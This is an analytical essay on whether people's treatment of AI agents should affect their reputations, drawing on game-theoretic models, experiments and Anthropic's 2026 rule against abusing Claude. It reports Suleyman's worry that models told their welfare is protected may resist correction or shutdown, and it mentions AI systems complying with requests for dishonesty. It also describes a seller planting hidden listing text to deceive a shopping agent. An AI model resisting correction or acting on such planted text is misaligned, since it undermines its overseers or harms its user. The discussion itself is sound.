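In the earlier calculations, selective exploiters do best if observers ignore how people treat agents. Selfish people have a similar advantage in Ao and Wu's model because they can defect against a moral AI that cannot defect in return. The model assumes that types with higher payoffs become more common, so conditional cooperators decline. In the example, their share falls from 40% towards 20%, where nobody adopts the moral AI any more. Everyone then earns nothing again, and fewer people would like to cooperate than before. The model shows unpunished exploitation, but it contains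 no reputations, so it doesn't test whether counting defection against agents would prevent it.

People seem willing to exploit machines, though the experiments described earlier found no penalty in some settings. People may also treat agents decently out of habit, even when it doesn't benefit them. Such habits slow the spread of exploitation but may not stop it if people can see that exploiters do better.

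A more serious difficulty is that reputation is often not the only deterrent. Ao and Wu list older ways of making a commitment credible, including contracts with penalties, deposits and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have delivered. If a buyer's agent releases payment only after checking the goods, the seller gains nothing by cheating it, whatever his reputation. The second premise therefore applies mainly to dealings these safeguards don't cover, such as informal agreements and transactions where the loss would be too small to justify a lawsuit.

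### When agents or their operators withdraw help

Exploiters could harm other people by causing AI agents, or the companies that operate them, to withdraw help. Ao and Wu consider what happens if players can refuse to interact after seeing the other's choice of AI. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people then no longer earn more than others, so conditional cooperators stop becoming rarer. But in other equilibria selfish people keep their advantage, so being able to refuse doesn't guarantee protection.

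The number of agents that must reject unfair offers depends on how people learn. In the ultimatum-game model of Song and colleagues, some AI agents receive offers and reject unfair ones. With 100 human receivers, when people copied successful behaviour only loosely, one such agent led them to make and demand fair offers. When people almost always copied higher earners, about 58 agents were needed. In that case, agents that made fair offers to everyone had no effect.

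An agent designed to help everyone cannot use this defence. Its operator bears the loss and may pass it on to honest users. If one user in ten exploits an agent and each exploiter costs the operator 3, the operator must recover about 0.33 from each honest user to break even, through higher prices or worse service.

Withdrawal therefore harms honest people mainly when it is imprecise. If agents can identify exploiters and refuse only them, exploitation no longer benefits them, and people don't also need to count it against their reputations. No help is withdrawn if agents cannot refuse anyone, although honest users may still bear the losses. The argument from withdrawal is strongest when operators know that some users exploit their agents but cannot tell which ones, while other people can tell.

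### Conduct toward AI as evidence of character

Observers who ignore how a person treats AI agents may miss a sign of how that person would treat them. Suppose a tenth of people exploit others when they can, and 60% of these exploiters also mistreat AI agents, compared with 20% of everyone else. Someone seen mistreating an agent then has a 25% chance of being an exploiter, while someone seen treating one well has about a 5% chance. The information is useful, but three quarters of the people seen mistreating agents would not be exploiters.

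The real figures are unknown. Some evidence, described earlier, links verbal abuse of robots to antisocial tendencies, and Harrell and Traeger found that dealings with bots affected how participants then treated people. The first finding gives a reason to count mistreatment of agents even if it only reveals a person's character, because counting it helps others avoid that person. The second suggests that mistreating agents may also make people treat others worse, in which case discouraging it prevents harm.

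*Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), an earlier account of the group experiment already described, reports a follow-up. After ten rounds in a group, each participant played one prisoner's dilemma that they believed was with another group member. People whose group had included a supposed AI cooperated about as often as the rest. But participants never had a chance to exploit only the AI, so the result cannot show whether those who exploit agents also exploit people.

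Counting defection against agents may also weaken the evidence it relies on. Once exploiters know that others judge them by how they treat agents, they can behave well toward agents in public. If they reduced their rate of mistreatment from 60% to 20%, observers could no longer distinguish them from everyone else. This would benefit the agents but not the people the exploiters dealt with later.

Someone may also be curt with a chatbot because they regard it as a tool, yet be kind to everyone they believe has feelings. At most, this kind of evidence supports caution towards someone who mistreats an agent, but it does not justify giving them the same bad reputation as someone who has cheated a neighbour.

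### Agents that act for someone

The harm is much easier to establish when an AI agent acts for a person. If a landlord misleads a tenant's agent about the rent, the tenant bears the loss. Nobody has to decide whether the agent has feelings or what the landlord's behaviour reveals about his character.

The loss grows as people use agents more. If half of all dealings between people go through the recipient's agent, and observers ignore how donors treat agents, donors do best by helping only those they meet in person. With b = 3 and c = 1, everyone then earns 1 per round instead of 2, and people bear the entire loss. They could avoid it by dealing with each other directly, but they would lose the benefits of using agents.

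Cheating an agent that acts for a person is still cheating that person, so an opponent can rightly reply that this calls for no new norm about AI. But observers still have to recognize that a person was cheated. In the experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, people exploited an artificial agent in longer games even though it was playing for a person. No one has tested whether observers would judge them as harshly as if they had exploited that person directly. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that little is known about AI's part in decisions to punish.

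People also have to be held responsible for what their AI agents do. According to Ao and Wu's summary, Köbis and colleagues found that people requested more dishonesty from a machine when they could give it a general goal or examples than when they had to specify each action. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that dishonesty will probably increase as people delegate more, because AI systems tend to comply with such requests. A seller who often meets lying agents has some reason to distrust the next one.

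If observers don't hold people responsible for what their agents do or for how they treat other people's agents, then nothing two people do to each other through agents affects their reputations. A record that names the person behind each agent would let observers hold people responsible in both cases. It would also keep a seller from punishing an honest customer for another customer's lies.

### What counting would cost

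Counting conduct toward every AI agent could damage cooperation among people. If there were ten agents for each person and encounters were random, only about 9% of a person's encounters would be with people. If only people acted on reputations, a good reputation would then be worth about 0.27, much less than the cost of helping. People would not keep helping each other under those conditions, though they would if conduct toward agents were ignored, as shown earlier.

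Agents that represent people don't create this problem. The person behind the agent receives the benefit and can later help or refuse the donor, so a good reputation is again worth b, no matter how many interactions go through agents. The total number of agents matters less than the number that act for nobody and never respond to reputations.

Some of those agents may gain nothing from help. If such an agent also acts for nobody, making people help it wastes c each time.

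Someone also has to detect the defections. Companies already monitor how people use their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) provides for detection and monitoring by a safeguards team. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. For a reputation to follow people from one company to another, companies would also have to share what they learn from private conversations. People who use chatbots to discuss their health or rehearse an argument would have good reason to object.

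Monitoring on this scale also flags innocent people. If one user in a thousand seriously mistreats an agent, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of those users and 99% of everyone else, about ten of every eleven people it flags have done nothing wrong.

Complaints are a less intrusive source of information. A customer whose agent has been cheated has a reason to report it and can provide the order and the receipt, so nobody needs to watch other dealings. The record can be incomplete, since counting a minority of acts can be enough if the people behind the agents also act on the record. Complaints are available only when somebody has suffered a loss and can notice it.

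### Copies, new names and false credit

Reputation works only if observers can recognize an agent when they meet it again. People can change their names too, but an operator can rename a program or make a thousand copies of it with little effort. If newcomers start with a good reputation, an agent can refuse to help and then return under a new name. The agent gains from this whenever a new name costs less than c, the cost of helping. The operator can repeat this indefinitely unless observers also count the agent's defections against the operator, or newcomers have to help before others will help them.

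Ao and Wu cite the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, as an early form of identification. It requires each agent to publish an "Agent Card" with details such as its identity, provider, version and capabilities. They note that this does not certify how the agent will behave. To protect customers, a reputation system would also need to link an agent to the person it represents, preferably without making that person's purchases public.

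When an AI agent runs as many copies, it can be unclear how many defections have taken place. A seller who misleads a thousand copies of a shopping agent has cheated a thousand people if each copy acts for a different customer, but only one person if all the copies are comparing prices for one customer who wants one kettle. Counting the people harmed gives a sensible answer in both cases, while counting agents does not. Copies can also make enforcement easier, since an operator can pass one copy's experience with a dishonest seller to all the others.

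Fake recipients are a greater danger. A person who can create agents with good reputations could repair their own bad reputation by helping one of those agents. The cost c would leave one of their accounts and the benefit b would arrive in another, so they would have helped nobody else.

Observers could close this loophole by letting a refusal to help an agent damage the donor's reputation without letting help to an agent repair it. In the earlier model, if only people act on the record, they still help agents and each other as long as br > c, the same condition as when observers count both kinds of act. The drawback is that honest people recover from mistakes more slowly, because only helping a person restores their reputation. If 1% of assessments are wrong and a quarter of dealings are with people, about 4% of people would be in bad standing at any time, instead of 1%.

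### A cheated customer and a broken promise

Maria asks a shopping agent to buy her a new laptop. A seller describes a used laptop as new in listing text that software reads but people cannot see. The agent buys the used laptop. Suppose the seller gains 1 and Maria loses 3.

All four premises of the argument hold in this case. If people ignore how a seller treats AI agents, he keeps his good reputation among customers who shop for themselves. The company behind the agent can block him, but that protects only its own users, not its competitors'. Maria is an identifiable victim, and she can report the fraud without anyone monitoring her conversations.

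How others describe the fraud may decide whether reputation deters it. If sellers lost help at the rates that Harrell and Traeger observed after a refusal, and a customer's help were worth 3, a seller would lose 0.52 × 3 = 1.56 for cheating a person and 0.41 × 3 = 1.23 for cheating a bot. For the expected loss to outweigh a gain of 1, about 64% of frauds would have to come to light if people thought of Maria as the victim, and about 81% if they thought the seller had only fooled a bot. The exact numbers come from a simple game with tokens, but they show why a review should say that the seller cheated a customer.

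In another example, Sam runs a chatbot on his own computer. It helps him prepare for a job interview, and he promises to tell it how the interview goes but never does. Keeping the promise would have taken him ten minutes and benefited nobody, unless the chatbot has interests.

No operator loses anything or withdraws its help, and the chatbot represents no one. The broken promise is poor evidence of Sam's reliability, because many reliable people would not consider such a promise binding. Somebody would also have to inspect his computer to learn that he broke it. The third premise has almost no support in this case, and the fourth fails.

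A promise to a chatbot can still matter when the chatbot represents someone. If an airline's chatbot refunds Sam too much and he promises to return the difference, he owes the money to the airline. This promise differs from one made to a chatbot that represents no one in who loses if Sam breaks it, even though the software could be identical.

### The dispute over Anthropic's rule

Sam's case would be different if chatbots had interests. That possibility underlies a dispute about a rule that Anthropic adopted in October 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists abusive behaviour toward its models as a subject of its new rules, which took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban applies only in extreme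 cases, when a user is repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction or the testing of models.

*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the main response will be for Claude to end the conversation, and that the rule's wording does not mention banning users. But Anthropic's general policy lets the company warn, restrict or suspend anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules, so a ban remains possible.

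This is not yet reputation accounting, because when Claude ends an abusive conversation, it withdraws only its own help, and no third party learns what the user did. A suspension would extend the consequence to all of Anthropic's products, but not to other companies or to people the user knows. The rule also covers only cruelty, not defection in general, so a user who politely lies to Claude does not break it.

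Anthropic's reasons must partly be inferred. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) points out that the policy does not explicitly cite "model welfare", the idea that AI models may have interests that deserve protection. But Anthropic writes that it is not sure whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and that it considers the question live enough to warrant caution, in the document it uses to shape Claude's values, which Suleyman quotes.

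Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, rejects that position. In his essay, published three weeks before Anthropic announced the rule, he argues that AIs do not feel or suffer and that consciousness is very likely limited to living things. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a text that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty are no evidence of an inner life. This is a strong objection to relying on what Claude says about itself, but it doesn't show that Claude has no interests.

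TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that in an interview he called efforts to protect model welfare "very dangerous" and said Microsoft would not take a similar approach while he was there. His main concern is control, and he argued that if developers tell a model in training that they will protect its welfare, the model will become extremely difficult to control.

That objection is to what developers tell models, and a company could penalize cruel users without telling its models anything about the models' own welfare. Later models could still learn about the rule from news reports in their training data, so this separation may not last. Suleyman also criticizes Anthropic for encouraging Claude to push back as a conscientious objector, and he might have similar doubts about agents that refuse people who have mistreated them. But an agent that refuses a seller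 for cheating its customer doesn't claim to have been mistreated itself, so someone who shares all of Suleyman's views could still want the seller's reputation to suffer.

The disagreement matters most when an AI is the only possible victim. If AI systems have no interests, a ban on cruelty toward them protects nobody directly, and its supporters must rely on the uncertain link between cruelty to machines and cruelty to people. If there is a small chance that they do, such a narrow rule may still be reasonable, because users give up very little by following it. Suleyman sees the risk of losing control as the larger drawback. Researchers could test for that risk by training two otherwise identical models, telling only one that its developers will protect its welfare, and comparing how readily each accepts correction or shutdown.
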